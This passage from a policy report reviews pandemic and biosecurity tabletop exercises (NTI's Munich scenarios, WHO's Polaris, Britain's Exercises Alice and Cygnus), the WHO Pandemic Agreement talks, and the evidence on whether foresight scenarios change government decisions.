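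Even the 271 million deaths in the 2021 scenario are only about 3.4 per cent of the world's population, well below the usual threshold of 10 per cent for a global catastrophe.

### Who would investigate the outbreak in Vestia?

The scenario in the 2019 exercise includes a formal request for a UN investigation. NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders on International Response* (2019) describes the exercise's four phases. *A Spreading Plague* (Cameron, Katz and colleagues, 2019) reports how the 18 players, all current or former senior leaders, responded.

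The fictional country of Vestia has a weak government that relies on foreign troops to fight an insurgency. In the first phase, people fall ill in an area that a terrorist group has recently left. Doctors identify pneumonic plague, and cases appear elsewhere in Europe. Plague occurs naturally and nobody has alleged an attack, so WHO leads the response. The organisers asked what would lead security bodies such as Interpol or the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to join. Players thought the arrangements between these bodies were poorly defined.

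In the second phase, antibiotics fail and most patients die. Scientists in other countries need genetic data to understand why. The players feared that the Nagoya Protocol could cause delays. Under this 2010 agreement, countries can control access to genetic material from their territory and claim a share of the benefits. One solution they discussed was preparing standard sample-sharing contracts before an outbreak.

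Two months into the scenario's outbreak, countries are closing their borders. Vestia's prime minister suspects an attack and asks the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The Secretary-General can do this through the Secretary-General's Mechanism, a procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Any member state can request an investigation, and the Security Council does not have to approve it. The Office for Disarmament Affairs manages the mechanism but has no standing team of inspectors, so it would have to assemble one from experts nominated by governments. The mechanism has never been used to investigate a suspected biological attack.

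Players disagreed about how urgent the investigation was. Those from health and humanitarian organisations generally thought treating patients should come first, while those with security backgrounds wanted to find the attackers before they struck again. Some also wanted to keep evidence about the attack separate from medical information, but doctors worried this would slow the response. Aid workers might not want to share data with investigators at all, because armed groups could then treat them as spies.

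In the final phase, a German laboratory finds that someone has engineered the plague. The evidence points to terrorist groups in neighbouring Carta, and intelligence reports suggest that a state may have sponsored them. The Security Council calls an emergency meeting. The UN had been working with a government that wanted its help, but investigators might now have to enter a country that opposes their involvement. Players also expected unrelated quarrels among the Council's permanent members to affect any investigation.

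The institutional gap is clearest for accidents. WHO can study a natural outbreak, and the Secretary-General's Mechanism covers the use of a weapon, but neither is well suited to a laboratory leak. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) therefore proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism to investigate serious outbreaks of unknown origin without anyone having to allege an attack first. NTI repeated the proposal after the 2022 exercise.

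This would probably save time, but it would not by itself get investigators into an unwilling country. Access was the main obstacle to WHO's investigation of Covid-19's origins. An international team convened by WHO reached Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the disease appeared. China then rejected WHO's plan for a second phase. In June 2025, WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens still couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not provided data the group had requested.

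#### What has to wait for an answer

Many urgent measures don't depend on the cause of an outbreak. Hospitals isolate patients in much the same way whether a virus came from a bat or a terrorist. Officials could delay these measures by arguing about who is in charge. In the 2025 scenario, cases rise from about 55,000 to 363,000 in four weeks, doubling roughly every ten days. At that rate, a three-week delay would roughly quadruple the number of cases.

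Yassif and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on triggers for action, as the asteroid groups have done. Governments would then respond to early warning signs before deaths mount, and accept that some responses would turn out to be unnecessary. Even a rough threshold may be better than debating when to act once an outbreak has begun.

Finding the culprits early does not necessarily stop the outbreak. In the 2025 story, investigators identify the extremists when fewer than 10,000 people have died, but 60 million eventually die.

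### Whose recommendations are they?

The organisers chose the death tolls in these exercises, so the tolls are little evidence of how well the players would do in a real pandemic. According to an episode of the podcast The Reason We’re All Still Here, the organisers of the 2020 exercise knew the players would fail to contain the virus, and "that was the point". In the 2021 exercise, countries that acted early did better, but a model built beforehand produced that result.

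NTI also wrote the recommendations itself. In 2019, players disagreed about whether the UN needed a permanent coordinator for biological emergencies, and some preferred to appoint one only after a crisis had begun, but the organisers recommended a permanent one. Governments had a similar argument over the UN emergency platform in 2024, and those who wanted less standing authority won.

The 2021 report states that participants did not help to develop the recommendations and were not asked to endorse them. Its foreword says that NTI was already working on three of the report's main proposals: a new biosecurity organisation, the Joint Assessment Mechanism and an international fund for preparedness. The proposals may still be good, but the exercise is not independent evidence for them. Open Philanthropy funded NTI's exercises in 2019, 2021 and 2025.

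In the 2025 exercise, players acted as an international commission of inquiry and judged ways to prevent the misuse of AI tools for biology. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of them wanted to wait and see. Players thought that WHO and the Biological Weapons Convention lacked the expertise and speed to respond, but they showed little interest in entirely new regimes. They most favored managed access, in which developers verify users' identities before letting them use the most powerful tools.

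This would reduce the number of people able to cause a catastrophe without requiring 193 governments to act at once. But it works only if the developers of all sufficiently dangerous tools take part. Players recognised that academics have a strong tradition of publishing their tools openly, and that the technology might advance faster than the profession could agree on rules.

### Willing partners and frightened rivals

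WHO's recent exercises focus on practical cooperation between governments that want to work together. Exercise Polaris, on 3 and 4 April 2025, brought together more than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies and networks, according to WHO (2025). Neither the United States nor China took part. The participants responded to "mammothpox", a fictional relative of smallpox that escapes from the Arctic permafrost and spreads around the world (The Independent's *WHO tests the world’s pandemic response with fictional ‘mammothpox’ outbreak*).

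The exercise was the first test of the Global Health Emergency Corps, a system for connecting countries' emergency staff and sending them where they are needed. Participants had to decide how to share information and deploy people across borders.

Polaris II followed on 22 and 23 April 2026, with 26 countries and territories and 600 experts. Emergency Services Ireland's *Simulated Response Exercise Prepares for Tomorrow’s Emergencies* says that each country activated its real emergency coordination structure. Activating these structures tests working procedures better than a discussion among former officials does. In PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity*, an official from Paraguay's health ministry identified regional gaps in warning the public before an emergency escalates and in standardising how communities watch for disease. WHO plans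 to make country and regional recommendations in an after-action report.

RAND's Viral Uplift games involve much less friendly relations. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The games belong to the same series as Robot Insurgency, with ten games and 119 participants, including senior American officials, analysts and subject experts.

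*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only made existing attackers more effective. They also had to choose between restricting AI models and pursuing particular groups. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help under either view of AI.

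The games are about what the United States should do, so international bodies have no decisions to make. But the story includes a problem that is mostly absent from the Munich exercises. A single accident could show many governments and groups that a new kind of weapon works, and more of them could then have to show restraint just as trust between them collapses.

### Which Covid-19 failures had governments rehearsed?

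Late notification was the most familiar problem. Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on cross-border disease, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. WHO learned about the COVID-19 cluster in Wuhan from public reports on 31 December 2019, and China answered WHO's request for information on 3 January. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. WHO declared an emergency ten days later.

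The ministers in Berlin had discussed almost exactly this problem. Gao had taken part in Event 201 about ten weeks before Wuhan's outbreak became public. The practice can't have helped much, because his agency did not control what the Chinese government disclosed. Exercises are good at teaching experts what to do, but their superiors may prevent them from doing it.

Governments had also rehearsed problems with sharing samples and genetic data, though the Munich players worried mainly about legal claims under the Nagoya Protocol. In early 2020 the obstacle was secrecy. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome by the first days of January, but the authorities told them not to publish it. A team in Shanghai defied the order and released the genome on 11 January, which let vaccine developers start work almost immediately. The government shared its own data the next day.

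The exercises may have taught the wrong lesson about travel bans. The Berlin outline treated unjustified restrictions as a danger, Event 201's organisers wanted travel to continue, and WHO advised against restrictions in January 2020. By April, more than nine in ten people lived in countries that restricted arrivals from abroad. Many of these bans came too late to help, but New Zealand's border closure saved a lot of lives. The exercises would have been more useful if they had covered which restrictions work and when.

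Travel bans discourage countries from reporting outbreaks honestly. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days many governments had stopped flights from southern Africa. The next country to find a dangerous variant may well hesitate to report it for fear of the same response.

The exercises had prepared officials for a shortage caused by slow vaccine development, but the harder problem during COVID-19 was that governments did not want to share the vaccines they had. Event 201's players had discussed sharing a scarce drug, but their scenario had no vaccine in its first year. In reality, several vaccines were ready by December 2020. Rich countries had already reserved most of the early doses, and India restricted exports a few months later. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

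They had also given little attention to failure in rich countries. In October 2019, NTI and Johns Hopkins published an index that ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic. Both went on to have high death rates. Nor had players faced a great power turning against WHO itself during the crisis, as the United States did when it announced its withdrawal in July 2020. (A new administration reversed that decision, but the United States finally left in January 2026.)

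### What governments agreed afterwards

Governments have since tried to fix some of these problems through two agreements. The first is a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations, adopted in June 2024 and in effect for most countries since September 2025. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries follow the rules. The committee can only advise, so a government that hides an outbreak still faces no penalty. The United States rejected the amendments.

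The second is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. Governments left the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, for later. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A country that finds a pathogen with pandemic potential quickly shares samples and genetic data.
2. Laboratories and databases make these available to researchers and companies.
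3. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests. At least half of this would be a donation, and the rest would be affordable.
4. WHO distributes the products according to need.

Developing countries want drug companies' obligation to share benefits to be as binding as their own obligation to share pathogens. The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from a think tank of developing countries, argues that the Agreement requires this because it puts the two kinds of sharing on an "equal footing". Almost all the regional groups that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 talks asked for binding contracts with manufacturers, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Governments with large drug industries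 worry that strict conditions would slow research and discourage companies from joining. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the whole agreement, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round also ended without consensus on what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases should take part, or how the PABS advisory group should work.

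Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with progress but no final text. Governments plan three more rounds between January and March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and still hope to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Countries cannot sign the Agreement until then, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

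Access to pathogens requires very wide participation, even though sixty is far from unanimity and one laboratory can make a good vaccine. That laboratory first needs data from the country where the outbreak begins, and nobody knows in advance which country that will be.

#### Did the exercises influence the agreements?

There is no public evidence that any exercise changed the text of either agreement, and Covid-19 is a much more obvious cause. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the international response to the pandemic, traces the treaty to a joint statement by political leaders in March 2021 (*IGWG 6 Statement*, 2026). The dispute over samples dates back to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu viruses with WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011, eight years before the players in Munich discussed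 the problem, governments agreed on a system for sharing influenza viruses and the benefits from them.

Some of NTI's ideas loosely resemble what governments later adopted. Yassif and colleagues recommended a graded alert system in 2021, mainly to provide earlier warnings. The amended Regulations added a highest alert level for outbreaks that are already very serious, and negotiators dropped a proposal for an earlier alert. Neither agreement creates a Joint Assessment Mechanism.

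The exercises may have had some influence through the people who took part. Jeremy Farrar, who played in the Munich exercises in 2019 and 2021, became WHO's chief scientist in 2023. But what he learned from the exercises would be very hard to separate from what he learned in decades of research on infectious diseases, including during Covid-19.

The effect of the new rules on the exercises is easier to see. In NTI's 2025 scenario, WHO declares a "pandemic emergency", a category that governments had agreed on only eight months earlier. WHO designed Polaris II to put into practice two of its recent frameworks, which cover emergency staff and national response.

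## What counts as an effect on policy, and what studies have measured

It is hard to show that a scenario or exercise influenced a policy, partly because people mean different things by influence. In the 1970s Carol Weiss and other researchers studied how governments use social science, and three of the uses they distinguished fit foresight well. In direct use, the work changes a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how officials see a problem. In symbolic use, officials cite it to justify something they had already decided.

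Suppose a health ministry reads a scenario in which an engineered virus spreads for weeks before anyone notices.

| Kind of use | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The ministry had planned to buy influenza drugs, and buys reusable masks instead | Drafts from before and after the scenario, and minutes in which officials give it as a reason |
| Conceptual | Officials stop assuming that the next pandemic will be influenza, but no decision changes yet | Officials' answers before and after reading it, compared with those of similar officials who did not read it |
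| Symbolic | The minister has already decided to buy masks, and quotes the scenario in the announcement | Records showing that the decision came first |

Symbolic use can be valuable if it helps a minister defend a sensible purchase against budget cuts. But the ministry would have bought the masks anyway, so the scenario did not improve the decision.

Forewords often include claims of wide use, such as the Government Office for Science's about its first AI scenarios, but these claims don't establish any of the three kinds of use. Readers don't learn which decision changed, what officials believed beforehand or whether the decision came before the scenario. The number of workshops held doesn't show whether any plans changed.

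### Reviews of government foresight

In an early review for the European Environment Agency, *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), Robert Lempert of RAND and three colleagues at RAND Europe collected 52 studies that evaluated scenarios. They found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits people often claim. Only one study measured the performance of organisations that used scenarios. It linked scenarios to higher profits in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, though profitable firms may have more time and money for scenario work.

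The evidence on governments was mostly about conceptual use. In California, managers and stakeholders of a water agency attended workshops that used scenarios, and came away with a better understanding of climate change and different views on how to respond. Researchers elsewhere mostly used climate scenarios as inputs to further modelling. In a 2009 article on scenario planning in public policy, Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro, who oversaw the review, concluded that governments mainly used scenarios early in policymaking, to raise and frame issues, and much less when choosing or carrying out a policy.

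Lempert and colleagues also noted that managers may reject a scenario if it describes a threat they have no workable response to. This point came from research on companies, but the problem is serious for Vulnerable World because a finance ministry that reads the scenario cannot make 192 other governments cooperate. Officials may take such a scenario more seriously if it comes with something they could do alone, such as paying for research on inspections.

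Twelve years later, the evidence had not improved much. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) covers Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The school, which advises governments on foresight, reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the field and held a workshop with leading practitioners. Policymakers told its researchers that foresight was valuable, but it was "much harder to show direct causal links" between foresight and a particular policy change. The researchers noted that many foresight exercises had identified pandemics as a major issue, but governments had failed to act or keep paying attention.

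The school cited Singapore's quick recovery from the global financial crisis as a sign of success. This is weak evidence, because Singapore also had large financial reserves and a heavily export-dependent economy that benefited when world trade recovered. A comparison of eight governments with different economies, political systems and foresight units can suggest good practices but cannot isolate the effect of any one practice.

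*Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government* has a wider sample, with interviews in 19 American agencies. It compares how they organise their foresight work, which is useful for anyone setting up a unit. But interviewing people involved in this work is a poor way to find out whether foresight changes decisions.

Few researchers go back later to check whether a scenario project had any effect. Elisa Oteros-Rozas and colleagues examined 23 projects from 2003 to 2014 in which local people helped to write scenarios, and found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two. Some of the other projects may have had effects that nobody looked for.

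#### The trouble with success stories

Much of the case for scenarios therefore rests on stories about particular organisations. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such stories extremely weak scientific evidence, because they reveal neither the method's limits nor how it works. A typical story, from MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, is that a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market convinced managers at the courier company UPS to invest in retail locations. That would be direct use, but the article itself treats the story as an anecdote.

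The most famous example of successful scenario planning, Shell's work before the 1973 oil crisis, is disputed. Advocates often credit the scenarios with preparing the company for the crisis, but *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) reports that Shell ignored the early ones, including one that anticipated a tripling of oil prices, because a small group in London had developed them without enough senior leaders. Later scenarios had more influence, though they were perhaps less farsighted. If this is right, the scenarios' accuracy had little to do with whether anyone acted on them.

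### Project Evergreen

The US Coast Guard runs the best-studied government foresight programme, which began in 1998 as Long View and became Project Evergreen in 2003. About every four years, participants explore several futures and look for strategies that would work well across them. The fifth round drew on more than 300 Coast Guard members and RAND experts over four years, according to Kelley and Schulman (2023), in *Coast Guard completes Evergreen V strategic foresight report*. Evergreen is still running, and Shapiro (2025), in *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond*, describes new reports on space, Antarctica, the seabed and "gray zone" competition (hostile acts that stop short of war).

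Peter Scoblic studied the programme for his doctorate at Harvard Business School. His *Learning from the Future* (2020) reports that it helped the Coast Guard plan for the long term and act in the present. His *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies* (2021) adds that repeated exercises gave leaders a structure for thinking about the future, and that they thought about it more as a result. In Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview on a foresight blog, he said that participants also came to think differently about time.

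This is good evidence of conceptual use, but the study was qualitative, so it cannot show how much anyone's thinking changed or what would have happened without Evergreen. People who have given days to an exercise may also want to believe it was worthwhile. Scoblic reports that even sceptics saw value in Evergreen and that it cost little, but he co-founded a foresight consultancy, which is a reason to want other evidence too.

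Researchers who looked for direct use were less impressed. *The Coast Guard* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes a 2020 RAND assessment of how the service plans and budgets. RAND found that none of the documents behind the budget had a "robust connection" with Evergreen's work, and that long-term concerns seldom led to specific actions. RAND was helping to run Evergreen at the time, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

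The think tank's own analysis is less convincing. Its author scored eight Coast Guard strategy documents for signs of strategic thinking and gave them between 1 and 3 points out of 15, while a Marine Corps document got all 15. But the author chose the Marine Corps document because the Marines had recently changed so radically, and apparently did all the scoring alone. The low scores also do not show that Evergreen had no effect, since the Coast Guard documents might have been even worse without it.

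Scoblic and the critics could both be right, because officers can learn to think further ahead in an organisation whose budget process gives them no way to act on that thinking.

Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) credits foresight with the Coast Guard's decision in 2005 to prepare more for Arctic missions. But Arctic sea ice shrank to a record low that summer, so the service might have paid more attention to the region anyway. The think tank's report notes that the Coast Guard, in its later Arctic strategy, acknowledged that it still could not provide the presence it considered necessary. In 2016, Congress's auditors found that the service could not tell whether its Arctic work was achieving anything.

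More recently, RAND's *Paratus Futurum* reported that input from players of a strategy game helped the new Commandant of the Coast Guard develop her strategy in 2022. That account alone doesn't show whether the game changed the strategy, but comparing drafts from before and after the game could.

### Experiments on judgement

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can measure people's opinions before and after they use scenarios. Most of these experiments have studied students or business decisions, and their results conflict.

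In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to estimate quantities such as a company's future profit margin and to give a range around each estimate. Their ranges became wider after they used scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. That is usually an improvement, since people tend to make such ranges too narrow. In 1996, however, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts of things like world population than a control group that read none.

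In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded another way. For example, a treatment that saves 90 per cent of patients sounds better than one that lets 10 per cent die. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions.

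The most realistic experiments involved American transport experts. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran three workshops for agencies choosing what to build over the next 30 years. In the first two, experts judged a list of investments, such as highways and ports, and stated how confident they were. They then spent the morning discussing one randomly assigned scenario and judged the investments again. In the afternoon they heard about all the scenarios and judged the investments a last time.

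By the end, 55 per cent of judgements in the first workshop and 69 per cent in the second had changed. These figures may overstate the workshops' effect, because there was no control group and people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Even a one-step shift in confidence counted as a change, and the second workshop used a finer scale, which makes small shifts more likely to show up. Average confidence in the second workshop rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

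After one scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements about investments that suited it had become more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. The experts' advice therefore depended partly on which scenario they were given. This is worrying for a ministry that commissions a single vivid catastrophe scenario, because the choice of scenario may push its officials towards a particular policy.

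Experts in the first workshop were also less likely to change the judgements they had held with the highest confidence. They changed 36 per cent of these, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the rest. If senior officials are the most certain participants, scenarios may affect them least.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between plans that ranged from fixed projects to flexible funds. After they saw several scenarios, support for the least flexible plan fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and support for a fairly flexible one rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This is probably the most useful result for governments facing dangers they do not understand well. However, half the choices were still for the least flexible plan, and the experts were not accountable for the consequences.

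The newest experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), also concerns flexibility. It used a business simulation in which players had to abandon a strategy that had worked before. Considering several scenarios helped them change course. This is encouraging, but the result may not apply to ministers, who, unlike the players, may lose their careers by admitting a mistake.

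### Why detailed stories seem likelier than they are

Scenarios can also make judgement worse. In experiments reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to consider detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. When they split a broad possibility into several specific ones and judged each separately, their probabilities often added up to more than 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because they could imagine how almost any story might come true.

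Suppose governments agree to ban certain dangerous AI systems, and an expert thinks the ban has a 70 per cent chance of lasting ten years. The chance of failure must then be 30 per cent. The expert next reads about four ways the ban could fail, and estimates the chance that each would be what ends it:

- A member state runs a secret project: 20 per cent.
- A company in a non-member state builds a banned system: 20 per cent.
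- Thieves steal a system and publish it: 15 per cent.
- A new government withdraws from the agreement: 15 per cent.

These probabilities add up to 70 per cent. If the expert still gives the ban a 70 per cent chance of lasting, the total is 140 per cent, which is impossible. Dividing every figure by 1.4 brings the total to 100 per cent and the ban's chance of lasting to 50 per cent.

It isn't clear which estimate was wrong. The stories may have made failure seem too likely, or the expert may have overlooked some real dangers at first. The second explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets for unprecedented threats, because people without help rarely think of every way a disaster could happen.

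A related mistake is to judge a single scenario more likely because it is detailed. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario needs five developments, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Scoblic argues in his dissertation that considering several futures stops people from fixating on one. But he warned in the interview that planners can still become attached to a good story and notice only the evidence that supports it. Telling readers that a scenario is not a prediction may do little to prevent this.

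### Joining scenarios to forecasts

In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, Tetlock and Scoblic proposed combining the two methods. Governments would first write scenarios to work out which futures matter. Analysts would then look for earlier events that are more likely in one future than in another, and turn them into precise questions. Forecasters would estimate the probability of each event, and officials would update their plans as the answers came in.

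For example, suppose officials give a 25 per cent chance to a future in which the United States and China cooperate on AI, and 75 per cent to one in which they do not. The officials think the two countries have a 60 per cent chance of letting each other inspect a data centre by the end of 2028 in the cooperative future, and a 10 per cent chance in the other. The overall probability is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 22.5 per cent. If the two countries do allow the inspections, the probability of the cooperative future rises to 0.15 ÷ 0.225, or about 67 per cent. If they have not done so by the deadline, it falls to about 13 per cent.

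This would fix a weakness of scenarios by letting officials check whether their expectations were accurate. It would also force them to decide in advance what would change their minds.

Some foresight practitioners object that the probabilities create false precision. James Derbyshire argued in 2017 that they encourage people to treat an open-ended future as if they knew all the possible outcomes. The example above has this problem because it leaves out every future in which relations between the two countries stop being the main issue. Scoblic partly agrees about false precision, but he thinks practitioners can make the opposite mistake and talk as if nothing about the future could be known.

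Forecasting is also harder over long time horizons. Tetlock's forecasters have a good record on questions about the next year or so, but he has found that experts' accuracy declines towards chance at around five years. Short-term questions can help only if they cover early signs that are connected to the distant outcome. A single defector working in secret might produce no early signs, so the forecasts could look reassuring until the catastrophe began.

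### Confidence after health exercises

Research on exercises has a similar gap. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises. Participants commonly reported that they knew more and felt better prepared, and exercises often exposed gaps in plans. There was much less evidence about whether the same people or organisations later performed better in a real emergency.

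Skryabina's team then studied health workers who had responded to a terrorist attack in England in 2017. Those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared for it. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns a real event, but it still relies on self-assessment. Keen staff may also be more likely to volunteer for exercises and to do well afterwards.

Organizers can easily measure participants' confidence with a questionnaire after an exercise, as NASA did in its asteroid exercise. To measure performance, researchers would have to wait for an emergency and then compare, for example, how quickly hospitals with and without recent exercises isolated their first patients. They would also have to check whether anyone had fixed the problems that the exercises found, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry did for British pandemic planning. An exercise could even do harm if it leaves people confident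 but nobody fixes those problems.

### Why rare catastrophes are so hard to study

Hospitals have regular emergencies, so researchers can compare many of them, but there is no second world without foresight scenarios to compare with ours. If a year passes without a global catastrophe, the scenario work may have succeeded, or there may have been no danger that year.

Suppose a foresight programme halves the annual risk of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe for 20 years would rise from about 82 to 90 per cent. Someone who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the programme worked should raise that to only about 53 per cent after 20 years without a catastrophe.

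The need for near-flawless collaboration makes this worse. Suppose again that a ban needs all 193 UN members and that each complies with 99 per cent probability. If a scenario made one government certain to comply, the chance of full compliance would rise only from 14.4 to 14.5 per cent. The scenario could have a large and well-documented effect on that government and still barely change the chance of full compliance.

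Officials also change posts. A scenario may influence a junior analyst who reaches a senior job fifteen years later and no longer remembers where the idea came from. A whole group may also learn something and then leave. RAND thought that the Commandant's 2022 strategy might last four years or more, but the Trump administration dismissed her in January 2025. A legal duty to assess catastrophic risks, such as the one Congress created in 2022, remains in force when officials leave, but their successors may not read the assessment.

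Researchers could still measure the earlier steps much better than they do. Before a workshop, officials could write down what they plan to do and why. A foresight unit with twenty interested teams could choose ten at random to go first and use the other ten as a comparison group for six months. Outside experts could then judge all twenty teams' plans without knowing which teams had read the scenarios.

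## The British record: pandemic exercises before and after Covid-19

British pandemic planning is the best-documented case of what a government did with the results of its exercises. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, can compel officials to hand over documents and testify. Its first report, *Module 1* (2024), draws on more than 200 witness statements. Readers can trace a recommendation from the exercise that produced it to the meeting where officials dropped it, which is rarely possible elsewhere.

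### Thirteen exercises in fifteen years

Hallett lists 13 key exercises between 2003 and 2018. Six simulated pandemic influenza, and five simulated fairly small outbreaks of the coronaviruses SARS or MERS. Some exercises covered the whole United Kingdom, while others covered one or two of its four nations, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have devolved governments that run their own health services.

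| Exercise | What it simulated | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, England and Wales, June 2003 | A growing number of SARS cases | Contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity were all important, and care homes needed a strategy |
| Goliath, Northern Ireland, December 2003 | SARS | Planners needed to discuss how to prevent the virus's initial spread, as well as how to cope with its effects |
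| Bennachie, Scotland, December 2004 | SARS | There were too many disease plans, and some were out of date |
| Cygnus, Wales, October 2014 | Pandemic influenza | Adult social care might not cope |
| Ebola surge exercise, England, March 2015 | Several Ebola patients at once | Specialist centres could handle one patient but would struggle with several |
| Alice, England, February 2016 | MERS | Testing had to be able to expand, and officials should compare quarantine with self-isolation |
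| Cygnus, whole UK, October 2016 | Pandemic influenza | Plans and services could not cope with a severe pandemic |

The same problems recurred. In 2003, the virologist Philip Mortimer also warned that Britain needed permanent laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds because it could not improvise them in each new crisis.

### Alice and the lessons from South Korea

In 2015, a traveller brought MERS to South Korea and started a large outbreak in its hospitals. MERS kills about a third of the people diagnosed with it. In February 2016, staff from NHS England, Public Health England and the Department of Health met in London for Exercise Alice, with observers from Scotland and Wales. In the scenario, three patients arrive at hospital, and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts.

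The participants asked how South Korea had managed its outbreak and discussed its quarantine of about 17,000 people, its screening of travellers and the use of hotels for isolation. Some preferred asking people to isolate at home, with daily contact from health workers.

Exercise Alice produced 12 actions. Officials were to develop a MERS test and a plan to scale it up, write a briefing on South Korea's response, and compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. These would all have been useful in 2020, but nobody was assigned to carry them out. Christopher Wormald, the department's top civil servant, told the Inquiry that officials had only partly completed some of the actions. They never finished the South Korean briefing or the quarantine plan.

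Even a complete response to Alice might have been much too small. At the scenario's ratio of 13 contacts per case, an outbreak with 1,000 new cases a day would require staff to trace another 13,000 people every day.

### Cygnus and the seventh week

Cygnus was a much bigger exercise. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, health bodies, six prisons and eight local resilience forums (partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies). The exercise included four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

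Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The UK Government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) found that hospitals, social care and mortuary services could not expand enough to cope, that organisations planned in isolation, and that the national plan was scattered across many documents. Its central conclusion was that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

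Starting in the seventh week made Cygnus a good test of an overwhelmed health service, but players could not practise stopping the disease early. Goliath had identified this gap thirteen years earlier, yet it remained in the most important influenza exercise.

In February 2017, a ministerial committee of the National Security Council agreed that the government should plan for different kinds of pandemic, examine more radical ways to slow transmission, and consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home. The committee never met again, and the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials set up the next month to act on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, left all three out of its work plan.

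### What officials had finished when Covid-19 arrived

By June 2020, the UK government had completed 8 of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus. The Scottish government had completed 14 of the 22 when the pandemic began. The UK figure dates from several months into the pandemic, so the UK government had probably completed no more than 8 by January. The remaining lessons in each case may have been partly finished or barely started.

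The finished work included a draft bill giving ministers emergency powers, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Officials had also done some of the planning for large numbers of deaths. They had not finished planning how health and social care would expand, or updating the 2011 national influenza strategy. In Scotland, the unfinished work included making sure staff had masks that fitted.

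The numbers are a rough guide because the lessons weren't equally important. Writing a new protocol is much easier than finding thousands of extra care workers, but each could count as one lesson. Even if Britain had completed all 22, it would still have lacked a mass testing system, because Cygnus was not about containing a new disease.

### Why so much stayed undone

#### A plan built around influenza

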